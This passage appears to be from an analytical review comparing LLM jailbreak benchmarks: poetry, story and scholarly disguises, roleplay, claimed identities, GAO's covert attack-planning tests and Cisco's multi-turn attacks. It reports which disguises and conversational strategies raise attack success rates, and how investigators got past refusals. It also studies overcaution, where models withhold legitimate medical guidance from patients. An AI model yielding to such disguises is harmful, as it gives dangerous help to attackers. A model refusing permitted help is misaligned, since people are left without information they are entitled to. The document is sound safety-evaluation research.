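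Judging errors could explain this result if the judges misread one model's answers in only one of the two forms. They would have to have repeated the mistake on different requests by different writers, because Grok 4 again did much better than DeepSeek V3.2-exp on the 20 hand-written poems, with an ASR of 35% against 95%.

A correlation of 0.77 is still substantial, and most of it comes from the gap between two groups of models. The seven models with prose ASRs below 2.5%, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, had verse ASRs of at most 10%, while the other 18 ranged from 23% to 77% in verse. In any comparison between the two groups, a buyer who chose the model with the lower prose ASR would also have chosen the one with the lower verse ASR.

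Within each group, prose scores were much less useful for predicting verse scores. The correlation between the two was -0.32 among the seven safest models and 0.47 among the other 18.

### Why prose scores cannot order the safest models

The prose scores are best read as containing almost no information about how these models would rank in verse. The correlation of -0.32 doesn't show that the safest models in prose tend to be the less safe ones in verse, because with seven models it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.9 to 0.6. The result also depends on the choice of a 2.5% cut-off. Adding Qwen3 Max, the next model up, changes the correlation to 0.12.

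Converting the percentages into numbers of unsafe answers shows why.

| Model | Unsafe answers in prose (of 1,200) | Unsafe answers in verse (of 1,200) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 107 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 116 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 | 7 |

In prose, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by three unsafe answers, with two other models in between. If the answers are independent, a count of about 25 typically varies by five from chance alone, so another set of similar requests could easily put these four models in any order. The difference between 10 and 27 is probably more than chance, but a small error by the judges could account for it. If they wrongly marked 1% of one model's safe answers as unsafe, that would add about 12 to its count, more than the total for gpt-oss-120b,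 OpenAI's larger open-weight model.

The verse counts range from 7 to 116, so verse prompts separate the models much better than the same number of direct prompts. This is a reason to test strong models with disguised prompts even if the only goal is to rank them.

The verse ranking may not reflect how well the models recognise harm. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may refuse more because they fail to understand the request in a poem, or because they refuse unusual prompts by default. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, the two models that did best in verse, are each the smallest in their family. The study included no harmless poems, so a model that refused all verse would have had a perfect score. Testing the models on harmless poems, such as one requesting a bread recipe, would help to show whether they were refusing because of the harm or because of the verse.

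### Do the poems ask for the same thing?

All of this assumes that each poem contains the same request as its prose original. The researchers discarded the fewer than 1% of poems that had moved into another hazard category, and they say they told DeepSeek-R1 not to enrich the harmful content. But a request can become more specific or less obvious without changing category.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, suggests that some requests did change. It used 1,200 AILuminate requests that DeepSeek-R1 had put into verse, and the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. The published rewriting instructions called for more than a change of form, including that each poem request practical guidance. If the original only asked for an opinion or a hateful remark, the poem may therefore have been a different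 request.

The poems also tended to replace explicit vocabulary. In a small experiment on 30 pairs of prompts, Sorokoletova and colleagues added rhyme to prose requests that their test model, Qwen3-14B, had answered safely. Seven of the 30 rhymed versions drew unsafe answers, but the researchers attribute all seven to the milder words they had needed for the rhymes. The verse prompts in these studies therefore differ from the prose ones in length and wording as well as form.

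Changing only the surface form of a request can have little effect. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) found that plain translations of 50 AdvBench requests into Mandarin, classical Chinese, Shanghainese or Cantonese never raised the attack success rate above 8% on either of two models.

If the poems asked for more practical help than the prose did, the rise from 8% to 43% overstates the effect of verse, because part of it comes from the change in the request. This seems unlikely to reverse the order of Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2-exp, since both models received the same poems.

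The choice of rewriter might explain a reversal, though. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all 1,200 poems, served as one of the judges and was also one of the models tested. DeepSeek's models had the largest average increase in ASR of any developer, at 62 percentage points, perhaps because they were unusually good at understanding poems written by a DeepSeek model. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that another rewriting model or human poets might have given different results.

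The researchers' 20 human-written poems provide a partial test. They covered different requests from the machine-written verse, but the 25 models ranked in almost the same order on both, with a correlation of 0.90. DeepSeek's three models did badly on the human poems too, with ASRs of 85% to 95%. The models' order therefore changed less when the researchers kept the form and changed the requests (0.90) than when they kept the requests and changed the form (0.77). This is fairly good evidence that form has a consistent effect of its own, but it isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek-R1 was given five of the human poems as examples of style.

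Using the same tool to reword requests can make different forms look more alike than they are. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested 370 harmful requests in five forms. The same translation software produced three of the four rewordings, and the paper attributes part of the positive correlation between the forms to this shared software.

The group considers its prompts too dangerous to release, so outsiders can't examine the pairs of prose and verse. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised that decision in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on his blog, Schneier on Security.

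### From poems to tales

If resistance to disguised requests is a single property, a model that does well against verse should also do well against other literary forms. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers wrote 40 cyberpunk stories containing harmful material and asked the models to analyse the plots. The three judge models were the same as before.

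The average ASR was 71.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again the safest model, but its ASR rose from 0.60% in verse to 33%, and GPT-5 Nano's rose from 1.47% to 38%. A low ASR in one literary form therefore didn't predict a low ASR in another. The study has no plain versions of the same requests, so it can't show how much of the 71.3% is due to the stories rather than the requests themselves.

Some developers also ranked differently in verse and in the tales. Meta had the fourth-lowest ASR of nine developers in verse but tied with Alibaba's Qwen models for the highest in the tales. DeepSeek had the highest in verse but ranked in the middle in the tales. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had the three lowest ASRs in both.

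The risk areas also ranked differently. Requests involving manipulation had the lowest average ASR of the four areas in the hand-written poems (44%) and the highest in the tales (95%). Only three of the poems involved manipulation, and the tales contained different requests, so the change may come from the material rather than from how the models respond to each form.

The table below gives the rank correlations for all 25 shared models, for the seven with the lowest prose ASR, and for the other 18.

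| Scores compared | All 25 models | Seven safest in prose | Other 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written and hand-written verse | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prose and machine-written verse | 0.77 | -0.32 | 0.47 |
| Machine-written verse and tales | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Prose and tales | 0.52 | -0.58 | -0.08 |

Over all 25 models, verse scores predict the order in the tales better than prose scores do. The seven safest models in prose are also among the eight safest in the tales, where Grok 4 ranks fifth. But within those seven, and within the other 18, prose scores don't help predict the order in the tales. The correlation for the 18 is about zero, and a shortage of failures can't explain this, because those models gave plenty of unsafe answers in prose.

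A model's ASR in verse predicts its ASR in the tales well among the seven safest models and poorly among the rest. The correlation among those seven is 0.89, but with so few models the true value could be as low as about 0.4, and all seven come from two developers. The published row for Claude Opus 4.1 also contains an error, since its safe and unsafe answers add up to 90%. If its ASR in the tales was 57% rather than 47%, the correlation falls to 0.76.

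The correlation of 0.25 between the two disguises among the 18 weaker models may be partly noise, depending on how many tales the scores cover. According to one caption, they cover all 40, but according to others, the same 71.3% average comes from the ten most successful tales. With 40 answers per model, noise would lower a perfect correlation only to around 0.9, so 0.25 would reflect a real difference between the disguises. With ten, most of the variation between these models could be chance. Choosing the ten most successful tales would also have inflated the ASR.

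Grok 4 ranked 22nd in prose but ninth in verse and fifth in the tales, so its prose score is the exception. DeepSeek V3.2-exp ranked 13th in prose, 23rd in verse and tenth in the tales, which looks like a weakness specific to verse. A single extra trait for "resistance to literary disguise" would fit Grok 4's results reasonably well, but not those of DeepSeek V3.2-exp.

### Five scholarly disguises

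The group's third study, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026), put more disguises into one benchmark. It again started from AILuminate requests and used another DeepSeek model, V3.2, to rewrite them as tales, bureaucratic jargon, fragmentary texts for interpretation, scholastic theology and stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each version also gives the tested model an interpretive task, so the disguise changes what the user appears to want as well as the style.

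Across 31 models, the original requests had an ASR of 3.84%. The disguised versions ranged from 36.8% for the memoirs to about 65% for the scholastic texts. These two disguises used the same source of requests and the same rewriter, so the gap of about 28 pp between them is a reason not to give a model a single failure rate for disguised requests.

The paper gives the overall disguised ASR as either 55.75% or 55.14%, and the increase over the original requests as either 51.9 or 51.3 pp. The higher ASR matches the simple average of the 31 models' scores. The lower one may pool all the answers, which would give less weight to models with missing replies. The paper also lists GPT-5.4 Nano among its models, but its results include MiniMax M2.7 instead. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, but anyone comparing a new model with the average should know which figure they are using.

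Only five models appear under exactly the same names in all three studies.

| Model | Prose | Verse | Tales | Humanities benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 33% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 9% | 57% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 23% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 43% | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% | 50% | 94% | 62% |

The models rank in almost the same order in every column. The three disguised tests give identical rankings except for the two Llama models, which are 2 pp apart in the last column. Five models, including two pairs of closely related ones, are too few for a useful estimate of the correlation, but we would expect this pattern if the ranking carried over from direct prompts and the scores themselves didn't.

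gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to 9% of the poems, about a fifth of the average for the models in that study, so a reader could fairly have called it robust to literary disguise. In the humanities benchmark, its ASR was 56%, almost exactly average. The other models tested were also different, so its position relative to the average isn't strictly comparable, but the rise from 9% to 56% is in the model's own rate and doesn't depend on the others.

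Part of that rise could come from the scoring. Judges in the humanities benchmark are told to label an answer unsafe whenever they are uncertain, and the printed template shows them the model's answer without the request. An essay on an invented theological dispute is probably harder to classify than a flat refusal, so the rule is likely to add more unsafe labels to answers to the disguised prompts than to answers to the originals. Carefully reading a sample of the doubtful answers would show how much this matters, but Galisai and colleagues don't report doing so. They say only that people reviewed cases on which the judges failed to agree or which the judges flagged as uncertain.

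Only a very large error would remove the whole gap between 3.84% and 55%, but a more moderate one could change the comparison between gpt-oss-120b's two scores, or between models with similar scores. Scoring rules alone can change scores a lot. In the verse study, Bisconti and colleagues compare their prose ASR of 8.08% with 20.11% from MLCommons' own evaluation, which used different judges and models.

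Near-zero direct scores are a problem here too. The benchmark's tables report each model's scores only on the disguised prompts, but the text gives enough information to calculate the direct score for three developers by subtraction.

| Developer | Direct ASR, by subtraction | Disguised ASR |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | about 0.3% | 29% |
| Moonshot AI | about 1.6% | 74% |
| Anthropic | about 2.7% | 17% |

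Anthropic has the highest ASR of the three on direct prompts and the lowest on disguised ones. Anyone choosing between Anthropic and Moonshot AI by direct score would pick Moonshot AI, whose model failed more than four times as often on the disguised prompts. The direct scores are probably too close together for their order to mean anything, as with the seven safest models in the verse study.

Anthropic's models had the lowest average ASR of any developer in all three disguised tests, so a developer's record seems to have some predictive value. There is at least one exception. xAI's Grok 4 was among the safer models in both verse and the tales, but its successor, Grok 4.20, had the fourth-highest ASR of the 31 models in the humanities benchmark. Both the model and the disguises had changed, so it is unclear which was responsible.

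The published scores also don't show whether the five disguises rank the models in the same order, because the tables break down each model's results by type of harm, not by disguise. Other researchers can now test this with the benchmark's public code, which is linked from Inspect Evals' *AHB*, an entry in a UK government catalogue of AI tests. They would get most of the data needed for an IRT analysis of these disguises if they ran every request several times in all five forms and in plain prose, and kept every answer.

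## Roleplay, claimed identities and cover stories

A claimed profession, a cover story or a roleplay changes both the wording of a request and the information the model has, such as who is asking, why they want the answer, or which character the model should play. People may invent this information to get harmful help, but it can also be true and relevant. For example, a pharmacist can reasonably discuss lethal doses with a doctor but not with a stranger. A lower refusal rate in these contexts can therefore reflect either a failure or good judgment, and some studies' results don't show which.

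### Research misconduct, from most overt to most covert

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) varies how openly a user admits to a bad purpose. It contains 270 scenarios in which a researcher wants to break the rules of science, for example by inventing data or hiding a conflict of interest. Each scenario has four misconduct versions, ranging from the most overt, in which the user names the misconduct, to the most covert, which reads like an ordinary request for help with scientific writing. In a fifth, benign version, the user asks for honest help with a similar problem, such as how to report missing data.

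Every version was sent once to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 judged the 21,600 replies, and three people labelled a sample of about 200 replies per version to check its judgments.

| Version | Refusal rate | Judge agreed with majority of people | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
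| Most overt | 79.4% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Overt | 55.5% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Covert | 45.4% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 28.3% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

Score levels clearly didn't carry over from the most overt version to the most covert. The covert figure is the least certain, because the judge disagreed with the majority of people on 22% of those replies. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, the true rate could be as low as about 23% or as high as about 68%, so models might actually refuse the covert prompts more often than the overt ones.

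The versions on the scale differ in phrasing as well as concealment. Both overt versions state the misconduct, yet models refused the "overt" version 24 pp less often than the "most overt" one. In the published examples, the "most overt" and "covert" versions often ask a question, such as whether something is acceptable or how to do it. The "overt" and "most covert" versions tend to tell the model to write the document. Questions may be easier to refuse because a plain "no" can answer them. In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues found that most of the models they tested refused questions more often than commands.

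Comparing versions with a similar style gives a fairer estimate of the effect of concealment. Refusals fell by 34 percentage points from the most overt version to the covert one, and by 27 points from the overt version to the most covert one. Concealment therefore seems to matter a good deal in either style, but the full drop of 51 points probably overstates its effect.

Refusal rates varied with the user's stated motive even when the misconduct was open. Models refused 90.5% of requests from users who seemed not to know the rules, 76.2% from users set on explicit misconduct, and 71.6% from users who cited pressure or convenience. Refusals didn't simply rise with how bad the user's intentions were, since the naive users were refused most often. The topics differed between groups, though, so motive may not explain the whole difference.

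It's unclear whether the models ranked in the same order under overt and covert framing. Meguimtsop and colleagues show each model's rates in charts without printing the numbers, which rules out calculating an exact rank correlation. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate fell relatively little under covert framing, while GPT-4o's fell a lot. That difference isn't evidence of a second trait, because a uniform increase in difficulty can also lower a weaker model's refusal rate far more than a stronger one's, as in the earlier worked example.

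The two Gemini models also received an extra instruction to begin each reply by saying whether they would proceed. Committing first could change what a model does next, so ranking these two against the other models wouldn't be entirely fair.

### Four covert tests by a government agency

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a much smaller test on the products that people use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how its investigators tried in spring 2026 to get Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to help plan attacks. GAO randomly assigned two of the platforms to a bombing scenario and the other two to one about attacking the electrical grid.

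At some point, the safeguards on all four platforms denied a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past them using what GAO calls common techniques. In under 12 hours per platform, they obtained information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack. GAO made that judgment after doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts.

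*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes more of the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts taken from a government standards agency, a nonprofit research organisation and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, choosing each follow-up based on the platform's last answer.

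The tests therefore don't compare a direct prompt with a disguised one. The prepared prompts may already have contained a pretext, and several things changed after they failed, including the wording and the length of the conversation. The false identities alone probably didn't make the difference, since the investigators seem to have used them from the start.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform only once and didn't disclose which platform produced which result. All four attempts succeeded, which shows that initial refusals didn't reliably stop a persistent user, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often such a user would succeed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance as low as 40% would still be compatible with the result. The results also can't be used to rank the platforms,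 because all four tests ended the same way. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards, so even the finding about refusals may not apply to their current products.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three fell short of its current policy. A refusal score that counted individual responses would therefore put ChatGPT's failure rate below 1%, even though it failed the only test GAO gave it.

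OpenAI's policy may be more permissive than GAO's standard. Both results could also be right. GAO says the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Many of the individual answers may have been harmless, so a benchmark that scores each answer separately could give a good score to a conversation that produced a usable plan.

### Roleplay

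Cisco uses roleplay as one of its strategies for testing models in conversation. The research lab Telos tested roleplay on its own in May 2026, on a very small scale. Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* reports results for 12 models on one five-turn scenario, run ten times per model. In the scenario, a user in a harmful roleplay starts to show signs of real distress, and the model should notice and step out of character. Scores run from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

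| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.669 |
| o3 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.516 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok-4, Llama 3.3 | 0.337 or lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.065 |

The differences between models are large, and with ten runs per model, the gap between the top and bottom is unlikely to be due to random variation between replies. But every run used the same scenario, and a different one might change the models' order.

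Telos also didn't test the same requests without the roleplay. Gemini 2.5 Flash might respond just as badly to someone who describes the same distress outside a story, in which case the roleplay wouldn't explain its low score. Testing this would require giving the models the same request with and without the assigned character. SORRY-Bench could be used for this, since it includes a role-play version of each of its 440 requests.

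Grok 4 was among the safer models in both the verse and tale tests, but it was among the five worst of 12 here. This fits the idea that refusing harmful requests written as verse or tales and noticing danger within a roleplay are different abilities. The evidence is weak, because the tests also differ in their harms and scoring rules. The Claude models did well in both kinds of test.

The right response in the Telos scenario also changes partway through. Playing a character may be harmless in the first message but wrong by the fourth, once the user seems to be describing their own life. A single refusal rate for "roleplay" would not distinguish models that refuse all roleplay from models that play the character and stop when they should.

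### The same clinical question from a patient and a physician

A model can also refuse too much. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold from patients medical information that they give to doctors. Gringras, a physician, wrote 22 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair are about the same clinical problem, but one comes from a patient and the other from a doctor asking about a patient.

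In one pair, the patient takes a high daily dose of a sedative and has ten days' supply left. Their psychiatrist has retired, and they can't see a new one for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give a dose-reduction schedule in all five runs, though it warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave a schedule in all five.

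For each problem, Gringras listed six to eight things a good answer should contain and marked those likely to conflict with a model's safety training. The table shows how many of these safety-sensitive items the models supplied, with half credit for partial answers. It covers eight of the pairs, with five runs of each prompt.

| Model | Asked by a patient | Asked by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3% | 87.1% |
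| Mistral Large | 79.0% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.4% | 90.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.4% | 54.8% |
| All five | 68.9% | 82.0% |

All five models gave physicians more of the items that conflicted with safety training than they gave patients. On the other items, the averages were almost equal (71.2% for patients and 72.9% for physicians), so the models weren't simply giving physicians fuller answers. DeepSeek V3.2 showed this most clearly, rising 18 percentage points on the sensitive items and hardly at all on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave physicians more of both kinds, so some of its difference may come from longer or more technical answers.

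The top four models are in reverse order in the two columns, but this is weak evidence that the ordering fails to carry over. Their physician scores are within 4 pp of each other, and with only eight pairs, chance could easily have produced the reversal. Llama 4 Maverick is last by a wide margin in both columns.

The size of each model's gap also depends on which model grades the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the answers in the table, including its own. On a separate 0-to-4 scale of harm from missing information, its grades show a gap between patients and physicians of 0.65 for its own answers and 0.38 for Llama 4 Maverick's. Grades from Gemini 3 Flash, the independent judge, show a gap of 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Maverick. Both sets of grades show that models on average withhold more from patients, but they differ on which of these two models does it more.

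The two judges used different scoring rules. Gemini 3 Flash's rules cap a reply's harm score at 1 if it offers at least one workable next step, such as going to an emergency department. Two physicians applied those rules to 100 answers, and their scores matched the judge's about as well as they matched each other's, or better. Much of the disagreement between the judges is therefore about whether a referral is an adequate answer, and a more accurate judge wouldn't resolve that.

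The pairs also don't isolate the effect of identity, because the two versions in every pair differ in wording, type of request and at least one clinical detail. The 13 pp difference is the combined effect of identity and these other changes. In the 14 pairs that the table leaves out, Gringras also graded the two versions against different reference answers.

GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it returned blank replies to 73 of 220 physician prompts, while it answered every matching patient prompt. Nearly all the blank replies had used up the permitted length, perhaps on hidden reasoning, although a content filter may also have caused them. Counting blank replies as refusals would have made GPT-5.2 look more cautious with doctors than with patients.

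### When a lower refusal rate is right

Gringras regards the information missing from the answers given to patients as a harm. Some of the difference between the answers to patients and to psychiatrists may be justified, since a psychiatrist can examine the patient and change the plan if it goes badly. Official US guidance recommends reducing these drugs gradually to suit the individual, and no guideline endorses the ten-day schedule in the benchmark's model answer. But the patient in the scenario has explained that they can't get an appointment, so withholding the schedule leaves them with neither the schedule nor a psychiatrist's supervision.

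A claimed identity is also easy to fake, and how much a model should trust it depends on who makes the claim. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a dangerous dose. A hundred are clinicians who mention their job, 890 are other people with honest reasons, and ten intend harm. If none of the ten lies about their job, everyone who claims to be a clinician has a good purpose. If all ten pretend to be clinicians, 9% of those who make the claim intend harm, compared with 1% of everyone who asks. A model that trusts the claim gives people a reason to lie, which makes the claim less trustworthy.

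Identity and purpose matter much less for some requests. No ordinary profession would justify giving a stranger a plan for a bombing, so GAO could fairly treat any success as a failure of the safeguards. With research misconduct, the purpose often makes the request wrong. For example, a researcher might choose to report a drug's effects over two weeks for sound reasons or to hide what happened later. When the user says less about the purpose, the model has less reason to refuse, and an honest researcher might send something similar to a covert prompt. Yet SciIntBench counts all substantive help with its covert prompts as failure. Meguimtsop and colleagues themselves cite *CASE-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark which found that context can strongly affect whether a request is safe and that models may disagree with people about whether it is.

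Measurement invariance is the wrong standard if the right answer changes with the context. A model that refused patients and physicians equally often would pass an invariance test, but it might be ignoring information it should use. Researchers would first need to decide the right answer for each context, then compare how often models get it wrong.

They would also need to include harmless requests in every context. In the imaginary example below, two models start with the same refusal rates, and then users claim a relevant profession. "Harmful" here means the model should refuse even if the claim is true.

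| Model and context | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no claim | 90% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Model A, claimed profession | 60% | 2% | 4.3 |
| Model B, claimed profession | 60% | 10% | 2.6 |

A test with only harmful requests would show the same 30-percentage-point drop in refusals for both models. But A has become more willing to answer all requests and distinguishes harmful from harmless ones about as well as before, whereas B has become worse at telling them apart. Both models now answer four times as many harmful requests. Whether A's greater helpfulness justifies this depends on how serious the harm is, while B is no more helpful than it was.

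SciIntBench comes fairly close to this design because it includes a benign version of every scenario. No model was both the most resistant to the most covert requests and the most helpful on the benign ones, which could reflect either kind of difference between models. However, each scenario has only one benign version to compare with its four misconduct versions. Separating the two explanations would require a harmless counterpart for each misconduct version, written in the same style and with the same claims about who is asking and why.

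## Single prompts and conversations: fifteen models compared by Cisco

GAO's investigators got past the safeguards by continuing after their prepared prompts failed. Cisco tested persistence on a much larger scale in its report of 27 May 2026, which covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. It also ran 6,986 attacks in conversation, where the attacker could adapt each message to the last reply. Each model faced about 466 of these attacks, spread over about 97 conversations.

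Cisco concludes that a model's attack success rate (ASR) on single prompts is a poor guide to its ASR in conversation. This is clearly true of score levels in Cisco's two tests, where the ASRs of eight of the 15 models differ by more than 15 percentage points. Five of those eight models fail more often in conversation, and three fail less often.

The table shows 13 models. Cisco's text states or implies both rates for nine of them, and SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) adds Claude Opus 4.6. The three approximate figures come from Cisco's public leaderboard. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explained when they launched it that its combined score weights the two tests equally. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* quotes combined scores for these three models, so their single-prompt rates can be calculated by subtraction.

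| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, conversations | Change in log-odds of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | -1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 12.97% | -1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | -2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | -1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | -1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% | -0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% | -0.3 |
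| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | -2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | -0.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | -2.7 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | +1.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | +1.4 |

The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both had an ASR between 13% and 14% in conversation and between 2.19% and 3.64% on single prompts.

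The average ASR across all 15 models rose from about 19% with single prompts to 28% in conversation. The report's title says frontier models "collapse" under pressure. This fairly describes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but seven of the models had an ASR below 14% in conversation.

### How far the order changed

Across the nine models with both rates given by Cisco, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.40. This probably understates the agreement, because Cisco's text mostly covers the models with the largest gaps between the tests, and the nine include all eight with gaps above 15 points. Across all 15 models, the correlation is between 0.47 and 0.51, depending on where the two missing Claude models rank. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

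As with verse, most of the agreement between single-prompt and conversation results comes from a gap between two groups of models. On single prompts, all nine OpenAI and Anthropic models had a lower ASR than all six from Google, xAI and Amazon. The same was true in conversation, except that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all fifteen. Among the nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, the correlation between single-prompt and conversation ASR is about zero.

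Two comparisons show that a change in difficulty can't explain everything. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off have almost identical ASRs on single prompts, but are 80 points apart in conversation, at opposite ends of the range. GPT-5.4 failed less than a third as often as the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini on single prompts, but twice as often in conversation. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance, although Cisco's error margins for conversations are somewhat too narrow. Cisco calculated them as if all 466 attacks on a model were independent, but attacks within one conversation probably aren't.

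Something besides a single trait must therefore affect at least one of the tests, and it need not be a disposition to refuse. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano are small models and, as with verse, they may have done well partly because they failed to follow what was asked, for example by losing track of a long conversation. Cisco reports no results for harmless conversations, which could help to check this.

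### Five conversational strategies

Cisco sorted the attacks into five strategies. Gradual escalation had the lowest average ASR, at 20.04%, and roleplay the highest, at 29.89%. Within each strategy, the models with the highest and lowest ASRs were between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points apart. Cisco concludes from these gaps that breaking down the results by strategy reveals differences that the overall score hides.

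The gaps within each strategy don't by themselves show that the strategies measure different things. The models are 80 points apart on the overall score, so the gap within each strategy would be about that size even if all five measured the same thing. A change in the models' ranking from one strategy to another would be better evidence.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, reports every model's ASR for each of the same five strategies. The models rank in nearly the same order under every strategy, with correlations between strategies from 0.88 to 1.00. The order is identical for roleplay, misdirection and splitting a task into parts. Each strategy's correlation with single prompts is lower, between 0.61 and 0.72.

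This is some evidence that the conversational attacks share a common factor that single prompts measure less well. That factor may come partly from the test, since the strategies shared a platform and the same kind of automated judge. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which is very small by current standards, ranked fifth on single prompts and first in conversation. Excluding it raises the correlation between single prompts and conversations overall from 0.62 to 0.83.

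All eight open-weight models failed more often in conversation, with an average attack success rate of 64%, compared with 13% on single prompts. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the published rates imply 1.7 to 8.5 times.

### Switching on reasoning

The most controlled comparison in the 2026 report is between Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and with it off. With reasoning on, the model works through a problem before it answers. This setting had a lower ASR on both tests, by about 10 points on single prompts but 45 in conversation.

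Percentages can exaggerate such a contrast, as the earlier worked example showed, but this one remains after conversion to log-odds. Reasoning was associated with a log-odds improvement of 0.5 on single prompts and 2.3 in conversations. If reasoning had only raised one trait that both tests measured with equal sensitivity, the two improvements would have been roughly equal. Either the conversation test is more sensitive to the trait, or reasoning helps with something specific to conversations, such as noticing where a series of messages is heading.

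In either case, a safety score for Grok 4.1 Fast needs to specify which setting was tested. A buyer who read the score for one setting and deployed the other could misjudge the model's safety score by 45 points.

### Two different instruments

Most of the prompts behind Cisco's single-prompt scores are attacks too, so the scores don't measure refusal of direct prompts. Cisco's leaderboard lists 55 procedures for building a single prompt, and only one is called "Direct Question". The others include encodings, personas and paraphrases. Nova 2 Lite's 34% may therefore reflect a weakness to a few disguises, and Cisco's results can't show how well scores from direct prompts predict scores in conversations.

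Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat research, told Help Net Security that single-turn benchmarks test models "in scenarios that attackers don't use" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). That description hardly fits a single-turn test built from known attack methods, though it may be true of other benchmarks.

The two tests also contain different requests. The leaderboard sorts single prompts into 21 types of content and conversations into 96 categories. In conversation, the average ASR ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, so a different mix of topics could change a model's score considerably. Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates but doesn't say in the report how it chose them. If it chose them because they had worked on particular models, those models and closely related ones would look worse than others.

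A conversation also gives the attacker more tries. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of single prompts. If every message in a conversation had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five would work is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0219)^5 \approx 10.5\%$$

The model's actual ASR in conversation was 11.16%. The same calculation gives 22% for GPT-5.2, whose actual ASR was 23.5%, and 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, whose actual ASR was 88.3%. The number five is arbitrary, and the assumption of independence is generous because a model that firmly refuses a request once will often refuse it again. The matches show that repetition could account for much of the rise in some models without any special weakness to conversation, but they don't show that it caused the increases.

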